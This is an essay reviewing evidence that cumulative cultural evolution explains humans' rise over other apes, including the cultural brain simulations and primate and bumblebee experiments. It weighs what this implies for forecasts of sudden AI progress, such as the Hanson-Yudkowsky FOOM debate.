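# Cumulative cultural evolution, the human jump and discontinuous AI progress

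## The human jump and culture as its explanation

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Since then, humans have spread over the whole planet and remade much of it, while chimpanzees have stayed in the forests and woodlands of Africa. One explanation is that each human is much smarter than a chimpanzee. The cultural explanation gives most of the credit to humans learning from one another, which lets them accumulate knowledge that no single person could have worked out. People who forecast artificial intelligence care about this because the rise of humans looks like a precedent for a sudden increase in power. Some of them think the cultural explanation makes a sudden jump in AI more plausible, and others have used it to argue that a jump is less plausible.

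The rise, or human jump, took a few million years, which is short by evolutionary standards. Social learning means acquiring knowledge from others through imitation, teaching or language, while asocial learning means acquiring it through one's own reasoning and trial and error. Knowledge is adaptive if it helps its bearer survive or reproduce. Many animals learn traditions from one another, so culture alone does not set humans apart. Cumulative cultural evolution is the build-up of knowledge over generations until a group knows more than any member could discover alone. It depends on what *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) calls the "ratchet effect", in which people keep earlier innovations and build new ones on them.

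### From apes to AI

The argument that connects human evolution to AI appears in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a forecasting group's review of the reasons to expect sudden progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. It has four steps:

1. Humans are vastly more successful, in certain ways, than their closest relatives.
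2. In evolutionary time, the distance between them is small.
3. So evolution got a discontinuous return somewhere near human-level intelligence, even if intelligence itself rose smoothly.
4. If that happened to evolution, it may happen to AI research too.

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure far above what its earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts measures such a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In chess programs' ratings, for example, an advance in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects go from modest to transformative. A takeoff could be very fast without any discontinuity if each step came only a little sooner than the one before.

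AI Impacts does not find the argument convincing. Jumps worth more than about ten years of progress are rare in technology, and the group had verified only around five. It also points out that evolution does not seem to have been optimising for the activities humans are good at, and much of the later debate is about this objection. It doubts that humans owe their success to superior individual intelligence, since superior group intelligence, "via innovations such as language", might explain it as well. If groups are what matters, step 3 is about what a population can hold and pass on, and a single AI system becoming as clever as a human is no longer the obvious counterpart.

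### The case for culture

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is the best-known advocate of the view that culture explains the human jump. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) begins with how widely humans spread. People left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and by 5,000 years ago lived in nearly every habitat on land. Local genetic change explains little of this spread. A tropical forager who moved to the Eurasian steppe, where temperatures fell to −20 °C for months at a time, needed tailored clothes, solid shelter and a good knowledge of unfamiliar game.

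The usual explanation is that people are clever enough to figure such things out. In a careful version by the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, humans alone evolved "improvisational intelligence", which lets them reason about cause and effect in new surroundings and invent what they need within a lifetime. Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee in some ways, such as planning and causal reasoning, but they argue that this is not nearly enough. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes the alternative, in which each generation selectively acquires information from the last, recombines and filters it, and passes on a larger and more useful stock.

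Some other rival accounts begin with an arms race in deception, in which better schemers forced everyone else to become cleverer. Others begin with runaway signalling, where displays of ability escalate because they win mates or allies, or with an unusual readiness to cooperate. Still others credit a set of instincts that includes language, intuitive physics, intuitive biology and social learning. Most of these accounts leave room for culture but disagree about which ability contributed most. Against the deception account, Henrich cites developmental studies in which children could use their grasp of other minds either to manipulate a partner or to learn better. The children used it to learn, even when doing so left them worse off.

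Most readers of this literature remember the explorers who starved. Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845 was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped its two ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation, scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning from their tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he survived.

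Because the Arctic is a harsh test, Henrich adds a case from the tropics, where foraging apes should find it easier to survive. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the forests of Darien, in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna. Their fishhook broke and they could not make another that worked, nor could they make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves by eating plants and a toad. Most stayed alive on palm nuts, whose acid dissolved their teeth, while monkeys did well in the same forest. Six men died before a British survey party, travelling in Cuna canoes with Cuna guides, found the rest.

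These anecdotes were picked because they ended badly, and the people in them had only a year or two, while hungry, to experiment. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For some forty years the group could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in its own streams. Its members were intelligent, experienced and highly motivated, and they remembered that the lost tools had existed, but they did not manage to recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862, the Polar Inuit took up the tools at once, and their population, which had been falling, grew.

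Food provides a different kind of evidence, because people often follow a recipe that works without knowing why. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, quotes long passages on this from Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter manioc, a South American root crop, contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking. This work takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate stomach trouble, and chronic poisoning would only show up years later, so a cook who experimented would probably conclude that the other steps were a waste of time. The Portuguese took the plant to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the recipe, and hundreds of years later chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some African groups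 have since developed effective methods, but these have spread slowly.

Traditional cooks in the Americas similarly add wood ash or burnt shell to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and prevents the deficiency disease pellagra. Henrich reports that when interviewers asked about the ash, people said it was just their "custom" and not necessary. Boyd and colleagues describe how women in Fiji avoid certain toxic sea creatures during pregnancy. The women agree on which ones to avoid but disagree about why.

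This evidence does not show how the practices began. A cook who cannot explain why ash is used may be following someone who, long ago, noticed exactly what it did. The African case is weak evidence against that, because a great many intelligent people there had both the plant and the problem, yet good solutions came late and in few places.

Boyd and colleagues draw on evolutionary models to argue that copying does not make a population better off merely by saving individuals the effort of learning for themselves. Suppose some individuals learn from the environment, which takes effort, while others avoid that effort by copying. When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who has learned something, so they do better than learners and their numbers grow. As they spread, they copy other copiers more often, and their information increasingly comes from a time or place unlike their own.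 Selection stops favouring copying once copiers do only as well as learners. Learners are no better off than before, so average fitness is the same as it was when nobody copied.

Culture raises the average only if it also improves the supply of knowledge. A hunter who can copy others can learn selectively, relying on his own observations when the evidence is clear and on other people when it is not. Someone who inherits a decent bow can try to improve it. Small random changes to an imperfect design help about half the time and large ones seldom do, but without copying, any improvement is lost when its maker dies. A learner can also combine one good hunter's sinew plaiting with another's bow shape and end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without inventing anything.

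If this is right, humans should stand out at learning from others before they stand out at much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested that prediction on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours on the same set of tasks. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causality, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger amount. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communication, and "theory of mind", which here meant following a gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

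| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| of which social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| of which communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| of which theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on tests of physical understanding, but toddlers did far better on tests of social understanding. If humans just had more general intelligence, they should have led on both. The result is striking, but much of the social gap comes from the social learning scale, which consisted of three trials. Without that scale, the children's social lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on three of the four causality tasks, though chimpanzees were much better at using a stick as a tool, by 74% to 23%. Herrmann and colleagues concede that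 humans might be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

The battery may also be a poor measure of general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. If the test barely separates monkeys from apes, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees may be weaker evidence of similar general intelligence. The social gap, in turn, may not reflect an evolved talent for culture. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis that traces it to the first year of life, when young chimpanzees can move about and explore by themselves, whereas human babies have to stay with their carers and end up watching them.

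### Objections

Human brains are about three times the size of a great ape's and use a lot of energy. Henrich argues that culture drove their growth, although their size and energy use look like plain evidence for individual intelligence. In his account, there was more and more worth knowing over the last two million years, and brains expanded to acquire, store and retransmit it. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others developed this idea in a simulation.

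Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems on their own than the more solitary Bornean species. That fits the idea that selection for social learning improves asocial learning too. If it does, anyone who makes this reply has to concede that culture would have made humans individually smarter as well, and we cannot use brain size to distinguish the two explanations. Direct comparison of abilities is messy too. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, grants that humans beat chimpanzees at a wide range of tasks, but notes that chimpanzees have better working memory and win at some video games that involve mazes.

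AI Impacts lists a related argument that brain size is the main difference between humans and their evolutionary relatives, so more computing hardware should bring disproportionately better AI. If Henrich is right that a large brain is useful because there is a stock of knowledge to fill it, the argument from hardware alone is much weaker.

*Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) challenges a common assumption in models of cultural evolution, that innovations are more or less random variation on which copying and selection then act. In its experiment, 1,243 people combined items to discover new ones, either alone or in groups of six whose members could watch each other. Half the conditions used pictures of real things such as stones and branches, and the other half used abstract symbols with the same rules. The search is large,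 since ten items already allow 285 combinations of up to three. With real pictures people did well, and groups whose members watched each other more gained more from the pictures. With symbols, people working alone did no better than programs choosing at random, and groups made no wider a range of discoveries than the programs did.

So copying is not enough, at least in this task, because people need some idea of what things are for before they can invent much. Yaman and colleagues themselves give the cultural theorist's answer, which is that this sort of knowledge is socially transmitted and earlier generations have refined it. Their experiment cannot really separate the two sources, because replacing a picture of a stone with a symbol removes both what people learned by handling stones and what others told them. Knowing that sharp stones cut is also far from understanding why a technique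 works. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of laboratory studies, solutions can improve along a chain of participants who have no accurate idea of why those solutions work, as long as each participant copies selectively from successful people. The purest version of the theory, with blind variation and no thinking, looks wrong to both methodical critics and sympathisers, but Henrich's own list of sources for new tools already includes "lucky insights" and "hard-won experience" as well as mistakes.

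Two animal studies published in March 2024 challenge the view, held by some researchers, that only humans can learn from others what they could not have invented themselves. On this view, other apes never copy know-how; each reinvents a behaviour already within its reach, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the right place. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned, each after watching at least nine successes.

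Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, using a box that a bee opens by pushing a blue tab aside and then a red one. Only the second push earns sugar. Colonies without a demonstrator never opened the box, though they had 12 days to try, or 24 in the case of one colony. Even the demonstrators would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator without being rewarded for the first step.

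If bumblebees can do this, humans are not the only animals that can learn what they could not easily discover alone. Neither study shows cumulative culture, however, because humans supplied the innovation in both and no animal built a further step on it. Three months of failure also does not prove that a chimpanzee could never succeed. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* (2023) reports a negative result, in which four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone flakes. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals "limited, circumstantial and contested". Still, if the basic ability is widespread, the question is why knowledge so rarely accumulates. The answer may lie in how accurately animals copy or how much they benefit from the extra knowledge.

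In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2023) raises the most damaging objection to any confident account of the jump. For roughly ten thousand generations, genes have evolved in conditions that culture had already changed, and this has hidden most of the evidence about what came first. Modern human children absorb far more from others than young chimpanzees do, but it does not follow that this ability caused the jump. Chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks they arose because their ancestors were unusually harmless. Fire, symbolic language or easier coordination might have come first, with better learning as a result. Kulveit also imagines ancestors who could always copy one another well and lacked only one particular short string of information worth copying, and whose jump would look the same to us today.

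Readers of Kulveit's post also disagreed about when the jump happened. One argued that Neanderthal toolmaking did not change for half a million years while the technology of *Homo sapiens* kept accelerating, which would put the jump near the origin of the species. Another thought the real break came with farming, about 12,000 years ago.

Kulveit's point weakens the toddler experiment as evidence about origins, but it does not affect the evidence from the starving explorers, which concerns what keeps humans alive now. Henrich argues that a change in ecological conditions let an ancestral primate begin accumulating culture without new genetic adaptations, and that the talent for learning grew afterwards, so his account does not require present-day abilities to have come first. But that claim is about events more than a million years ago, and how the accumulation began is what a forecaster of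 sudden jumps most needs to understand.

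## How the cultural brain model produces a take-off

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated populations whose brains and culture evolve together to work out how knowledge could begin to accumulate. The hypothesis in the title, which covers animals in general, is that natural selection favoured brains for storing and managing learned knowledge, whether animals learned it from others or on their own. The Cumulative Cultural Brain Hypothesis is a set of further predictions from the same simulation, about the rare conditions in which brain size, knowledge and group size increase one another until a species becomes something like humans. Either hypothesis could be true without the other.

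The simulation rests on three assumptions:

1. A larger brain costs more. It needs more calories, makes birth harder and takes longer to develop.
2. A larger brain can hold more adaptive knowledge.
3. More adaptive knowledge means more offspring, a lower chance of dying before reproducing, or both.

"Size" here is shorthand for whatever makes a brain more capable, including its complexity and neuron density. Nothing in the list directly links big brains to big groups or makes copying better than thinking for oneself, so if those patterns appear, they result from how the items on the list interact.

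### One generation

The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals. Each individual has a single parent, so a group of 10 corresponds to about 40 real animals. Every brain starts empty with size 1, and in the main runs nobody copies anybody at first. Each generation then goes through birth, learning, migration and selection.

Children inherit their parent's brain size, tendency to copy, willingness to copy non-parents, and ability to pick knowledgeable non-parents to copy. Mutations occasionally change these traits. A group can support 10 members, plus 10 more for each unit of average knowledge, so a group that averages 5 units can grow to about 60. Individuals who know more than their neighbours may also have more children than average.

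Next, each child learns either from its parent or alone. What it can learn alone depends on the size of its brain, and what it can copy depends on how much the teacher knows. Both involve chance, so a pupil occasionally ends up knowing more than the teacher, which is how copying can add to the stock of knowledge. Brain size limits how much anyone can know. A second round of learning represents a longer childhood, in which the young can try again alone or copy someone other than their parent. The team deliberately made this round harder for copiers, who learn nothing in it unless they are also willing to copy non-parents.

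One individual in ten then moves to another group, taking its knowledge with it. Finally, some die at a rate that depends on brain size and knowledge, and the survivors become the parents of the next generation. The simulation ran for 200,000 generations. At 25 to 30 years each, that is 5 to 6 million years, about the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

The team set four numbers before each run and held them constant throughout it:

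| Parameter | What it controls | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission fidelity | The share of a teacher's knowledge that a pupil acquires, on average | 0.75 to 1 |
| Asocial learning efficacy | The share of its brain that an individual can fill alone, on average | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Ecological richness | How much knowledge lowers the risk of death | 0 to 2 |
| Reproductive skew | How strongly births go to those who know most | 0 to 1 |

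### What a big brain costs

The chance of dying in the selection stage is

death rate = (b² ÷ 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where b is brain size, a is knowledge, λ is ecological richness and e is about 2.718. The first part is the death rate for an empty brain. At size 50 it is 2,500 ÷ 10,000, or 25%, and at size 100 it is 100%. Doubling a brain quadruples its cost, a steeper penalty than AI systems need face.

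The second part shows how knowledge reduces the risk of death from a larger brain. The reduction depends on how full the brain is. With a richness of 1, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 15% chance of dying if the brain is half full and 9% if it is full. With a richness of 2, those figures fall to 9% and 3%. (Some plain-text copies of the paper drop the fraction bar in the exponent, which turns a ratio into a product and makes the death rate for a half-full brain of size 50 almost zero.) If the same 50 units of knowledge are in a brain of size 100, the death rate at a richness of 2 rises from 3% to 37%. A mutant copier with a bigger brain than anyone around it is in roughly this position, because nobody around it has enough knowledge to fill the extra space.

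Larger brains have a higher death rate even when they are full. At a richness of 2, the death rate is 14% for a full brain of size 100 and 3% for one of size 50. Greater richness lowers the death rate of a large brain, but survival alone never favours the larger brain. The benefit comes through births, because knowledgeable groups support more members and knowledgeable individuals may have more children. In the supplement to *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues solve a simpler version of the model with algebra, and there too the whole benefit of a larger brain comes through the birth rate.

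### When culture accumulates

Muthukrishna and colleagues count a simulated species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. This puts the group's average about three standard deviations above what a lone learner would typically reach. They call the cut-off arbitrary. It also partly rules out species of very good solitary learners, because when individuals can fill 90% of their brains unaided, a group can hardly get far enough ahead of them to meet it.

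Whether cumulative culture evolves depends most on transmission fidelity. In runs that start with everyone copying, it evolves under a wide range of the other settings once fidelity exceeds about 85%. In runs that start with everyone learning alone, which the team considers more realistic, fidelity has to be close to 100%. The handicap on copiers may exaggerate this requirement.

Fidelity has a large effect because halving the error rate doubles the number of times a skill is passed on before someone fails to learn it. If each learner succeeds 90% of the time, the skill passes along a chain of about 10 links on average. At 95% the chain has about 20 links, and at 99% about 100, so improvements lengthen the chain most when copying is already good. In a 2012 model of how groups lose traits, the biologists Lewis and Laland found that fidelity mattered more for cumulative culture than new inventions,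 improvements or combinations of old ideas. In the 2018 simulation, imperfect copying loses a fraction of the teacher's knowledge. At a fidelity of 0.75, lucky learning and a good choice of teachers must add 33% in each generation to keep the stock of knowledge from shrinking. At 0.99 they need to add only 1%.

Copying is useless when nobody knows anything, so the starting point matters. Even in runs where everyone copies at first, asocial learners, who work things out for themselves, soon take over. Copying becomes useful only once they have built up enough knowledge to copy. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this a "bootstrapping problem". Asocial learning has to be good enough to create a stock of knowledge, but if it is too good, copying never catches on. When copying does spread, brains shrink for a while, because copiers can use what the asocial learners worked out without needing the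 brains to work it out themselves. Brains start growing again once most of the population copies.

Skew has an even narrower best range, around 0.01. At that value, a parent whose knowledge is 10 units above the group's average can expect about 11% more children than one whose knowledge is 10 units below it. At 0.05 the advantage is 65%, and cumulative culture is significantly less common. At 1, the top of the range, the better-informed parent has more than 20,000 times the other's chance of a birth. Selection that strong quickly produces big-brained individuals that learn alone, because that is the fastest way to know more when there is little to copy. It also removes the variation in copying that the population would need later, and many of these populations die out. At zero, knowledge brings an individual no extra children, and selection for it is too weak. Muthukrishna and colleagues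 interpret the best range as something close to monogamy, or a society that shares food and childcare, though they note that culture may have produced such arrangements in humans.

### Comparison with living primates

To check the simulation against nature, the team treated the end state of each run as a species and measured how traits vary together across these species. A correlation of 1 means two traits rise in perfect step, and 0 means they have no relationship.

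| Traits compared | Simulated, mostly social learners | Simulated, mostly asocial learners | Real primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 (0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry) |
| Brain size and juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

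The top two rows look good, but they are nearly the same result. Field researchers count how often they see animals copy, so the team multiplied each simulated species' tendency to copy by its group size. Among the mostly social learners, that measure correlates with group size at 0.98. A rival theory, the Social Brain Hypothesis, also predicts that brain size rises with group size, because life in a large group is mentally demanding. The cultural brain model better explains why the link is strong in primates and absent in hoofed animals and carnivores, which copy less. This explanation is hard to test properly because there is little published data on species that rarely copy.

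The juvenile period is a worse match than the table suggests. The weak positive correlation of 0.17 appears only when the simulation results include the most extreme copiers, which the team compares to humans and their extinct relatives. Among moderate copiers, where the team places chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, the correlation is −0.08 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation of 0.61 in real data comes from primate species in general. The mismatch arises partly because the simulation has no childhood. It uses the chance of copying a non-parent in the second round as a stand-in, which is closer to adolescence, and the team admits that the comparison is imperfect. I would not treat these two rows as strong evidence for or against the model.

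### A threshold is not a jump

The threshold at 0.85 comes from comparing separate runs after 200,000 generations, each with its own constant copying fidelity. No simulated species ever crosses it, so the argument about AI can't use the threshold to show that evolution produced a sudden leap once copying became good enough. A species that did cross it could still change slowly, even though the threshold is sharp.

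In the supplement's algebra, a species comes to rely entirely on copying if copying the best available teacher yields more knowledge than learning alone, and otherwise it stops copying. Suppose individuals who learn alone fill 70% of their brains with knowledge, and the best teacher knows as much as a pupil's brain can hold. At a copying fidelity of 0.69, everyone learns alone and fills 70%. At 0.71, everyone copies and fills 71%. Crossing the threshold therefore switches the whole species from learning alone to copying but barely changes how much it knows. The formulas for the best brain size also give the same value at the threshold.

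The full simulation includes feedback that the algebra leaves out, and one of its results does favour a jump. At a fidelity of 0.9, for example, there are many settings where a population that starts out copying can reach cumulative culture but one that starts out learning alone continues to do so. The same conditions can therefore lead to two very different outcomes. A species could remain solitary learners for a very long time until something pushed it towards cumulative culture, and the resulting change would be large. This makes sudden change plausible, but it doesn't establish how long the transition would take.

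The 2018 paper does not settle how sudden the take-off is. Its graphs of brain size and copying over the generations average over many different settings. An average of many sudden jumps at different times looks like a gentle slope, so the graphs neither show jumps nor rule them out. In early tests, the population growth rate changed how fast evolution went but not where it ended up, so the team picked a reasonable value. That was fine for a study of end states, but it means the results are not a reliable guide to speed.

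A run in which the conditions themselves change would be needed. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that fidelity would rise if it could evolve, and letting it evolve is among the improvements they most want to make. They also speculate that as East African forests thinned into savannah, big brains that relied on individual learning became harder to feed, and copying became an easier way to sustain them. Testing that would mean changing the richness of the environment partway through a run.

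### A second simulation

In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) built a different model, which they designed before the 2018 paper came out and did not change after reading it. Knowledge in this model consists of separate skills, each with its own size and usefulness. People rarely invent skills, can forget them, and need enough memory to learn them. More memory requires a bigger brain, and parents have to gather more food to raise a child with a bigger brain.

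In the simplest version of the model, everyone belongs to one group, and useful skills help their holders get a larger share of the food. Copying a skill always works if the learner has enough free memory. Memory starts at zero and is a slight burden while there is nothing to remember, so selection holds the average at about 0.3. A typical skill takes up 1. Little changes during this "dormant phase". Eventually someone with an unusually large memory invents a skill that is unusually useful and takes up unusually little memory. A larger memory then becomes an advantage. As memories grow, the group preserves more skills, which makes a larger memory even more of an advantage.

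This is a take-off in time, with a wait followed by acceleration, and it can start without any change in the environment. Markov and Markov describe the same pattern in an older model by Gavrilets and Vose, who called it a "cognitive explosion". Markov and Markov's model builds on that one, so the two are not independent.

The speed comes largely from the set-up, though. Markov and Markov chose high mutation rates and powerful skills so that runs would settle within 70,000 simulated years, whereas human brains took about two million years to grow. Brain growth in the model also slows down, because a large memory takes most of a lifetime to fill, small skills spread more easily than large ones, and eventually the drawbacks of a bigger brain outweigh its benefits. Brains then shrink a little. Human culture has instead sped up, and Markov and Markov think the model differs because nobody in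 it can improve a skill or build on it. So the model shows how a species could start collecting knowledge, but not the ratchet effect of improving on it.

It fills one gap in the 2018 study by letting the ability to learn from others evolve. In one set of runs, a species whose brains started at 20 units had no initial chance of copying a skill successfully, and perfect copying would have required 30 extra units. Where groups competed strongly and some skills benefited the whole group, the success rate still rose to about 0.9. Where skills benefited only the group and there were no rival groups, the process never started. Tripling the rate of invention made little difference and slightly reduced brain size, while doubling lifespan raised the number of skills an average person knew from about 17 to about 37. This fits Lewis and Laland's emphasis on keeping knowledge over creating it.

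The two simulations agree much less about what a take-off requires. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) stress the choice of knowledgeable teachers and the way knowledge lets groups grow. Markov and Markov (2020) include neither, since their learners pick teachers at random and the food supply is fixed, but they still get a take-off. In the 2018 model, strong rewards for knowledgeable individuals tend to prevent cumulative culture because they favour big-brained individuals who learn alone. In the 2020 model, such rewards can drive the whole process, because a bigger brain does not make anyone more inventive and nobody can succeed by learning alone. I therefore think the feedback between brains and culture is better supported than any particular list of conditions for starting it.

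## Whether the human jump predicts sudden progress in AI

If brains and culture drove each other's growth, forecasters have a mechanism to explain the human jump, as well as the jump itself as a precedent. The mechanism helps answer two common objections to treating the jump as a warning about AI: that evolution was not optimising for intelligence, and that humans do not owe their success to intelligence.

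A defender can answer the first objection with the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which selection could favour both bigger brains and more copying. In that sense evolution did push towards the abilities that made humans powerful. The defender can answer the second by saying that learning from others is itself an ability of individual brains, and that toddlers are far better at it than chimpanzees. Human success still came from a change in minds, even if not the change people usually mean when they call humans smarter.

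The second reply is sound but limited. It preserves the claim that a modest change in brains had enormous effects, although those effects took thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge to appear. Culture is also only one of several plausible explanations of the jump, so the cultural account should raise a forecaster's expectation of sudden AI progress only a little. The first reply is weaker because it depends heavily on when selection began to favour these abilities.

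### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who keeps the gains

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM" and, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, had a timescale of weeks or hours in mind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Both accepted that humans had displaced other apes because of a head start on something new, but they disagreed about whether a small AI project could do the same to the rest of the world.

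Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the main reason human brains took over and Engelbart did not was how directly each process improved itself.

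Hanson also observed that the gains from farming and industry were less lopsided than those from some earlier innovations, mainly because information had become "much leakier". He applied the idea to human origins in a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains*, in which two observers who have never seen an intelligent being argue about what humans with language might achieve. Hanson pointed out that useful genes rarely cross between species, so when the human line evolved a better brain, chimpanzees could not acquire it, and it spread only as humans spread. But innovations among humans also spread by imitation and communication, so whoever has them first gains less of a lead.

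In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) agrees that hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their genetic improvements had kept spreading to other primates. He compares this with national economies. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. The remaining dispute is over whether AI innovations would spread between projects. If AI systems are alike enough to trade improvements, no single project pulls far ahead. If designs differ so much that retraining a system is easier than transplanting another system's abilities, or if projects keep their methods secret, the gap between two projects starts to resemble the gap between two species. Even if AI systems traded improvements freely, people could not install the better algorithms in their own brains.

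The cultural account supports Hanson on one point. On this account, human power is shared across a population, and chimpanzees got none of it because they were a separate species. The human jump is therefore poor evidence that one AI project would outrun all the others. The account has much less bearing on how fast AI systems as a group might outrun humans.

### Did better brains get harder to build?

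*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also uses human evolution to estimate what happens when a mind uses its gains to improve itself further. It uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how a small change in the return on each step can determine whether growth levels off or continues. As long as each neutron led on average to slightly less than one more, the reactor's activity rose and then levelled off each time the operators pulled a control rod out a little further. When the average reached 1.0006, activity doubled every two minutes and kept rising until the operators shut the reactor down.

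Yudkowsky argues that returns to better brains did not fall much during hominid evolution. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of roughly 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does, it takes about

2 × ln(N) ÷ s generations,

where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes almost 9,000. So if each improvement had been worth much less than the last, brain evolution would have slowed to a crawl. Brains kept growing instead, at a steady or rising pace. Yudkowsky infers that an AI researcher who could use each gain to find the next should make progress at an accelerating rate.

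However, the argument draws a conclusion about intelligence from a formula about fitness. Yudkowsky concedes that gains in fitness might not be proportional to gains in intelligence if small mental advantages brought outsized rewards, for example because everyone wanted the cleverest mate. The cultural account gives another reason they might not be. As a group accumulates useful knowledge, the same small improvement in learning adds more to fitness, because there is more to learn. Brain evolution could then have continued at the same pace even while real improvements in thinking became harder to find. Anyone who believes the cultural explanation therefore has less reason to accept this argument for fast AI progress.

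### A step from zero to one

The cultural account can also support a case against a jump in AI progress. On this view, the large change comes from gaining any ability to accumulate knowledge. A species without that ability may change its surroundings little over millions of years, while one with even a slight ability will eventually transform them. Modest improvements after that bring no comparable break. The first humans had no richer culture to join, so they had to create their own. An AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would find a world economy already running. It would probably join that economy, like a brilliant professor or a worker whom employers can copy cheaply, and speed up technology without founding a civilisation of its own.

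Yudkowsky had already argued both sides of a version of this in 2013. He suggested that humans may be barely over the threshold, since nobody can transfer a complete skill to someone else or make a thousand copies of Einstein. But the first limited ability to share knowledge may still have brought the biggest gain. A thousand people who pass on a little of what they know might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while a thousand perfect communicators might not outdo a hundred million who pass on a little. However, if the gain comes only once, it is hard to explain why the printing press brought such large returns long after speech and writing. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed thresholds of this kind, but was "extremely skeptical" that none lay ahead.

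The zero-to-one argument is persuasive about an AI that is only slightly better. But many of the limits on human accumulation are biological: people sleep, age and die, they cannot copy themselves, and every generation has to start learning from nothing. Software doesn't have these limits, so AI need not follow the human path, whether humans rose through culture or through individual cleverness. If the zero-to-one step is behind us, forecasters have one less reason to expect a jump, but copying, speed or larger computers might still cause one.

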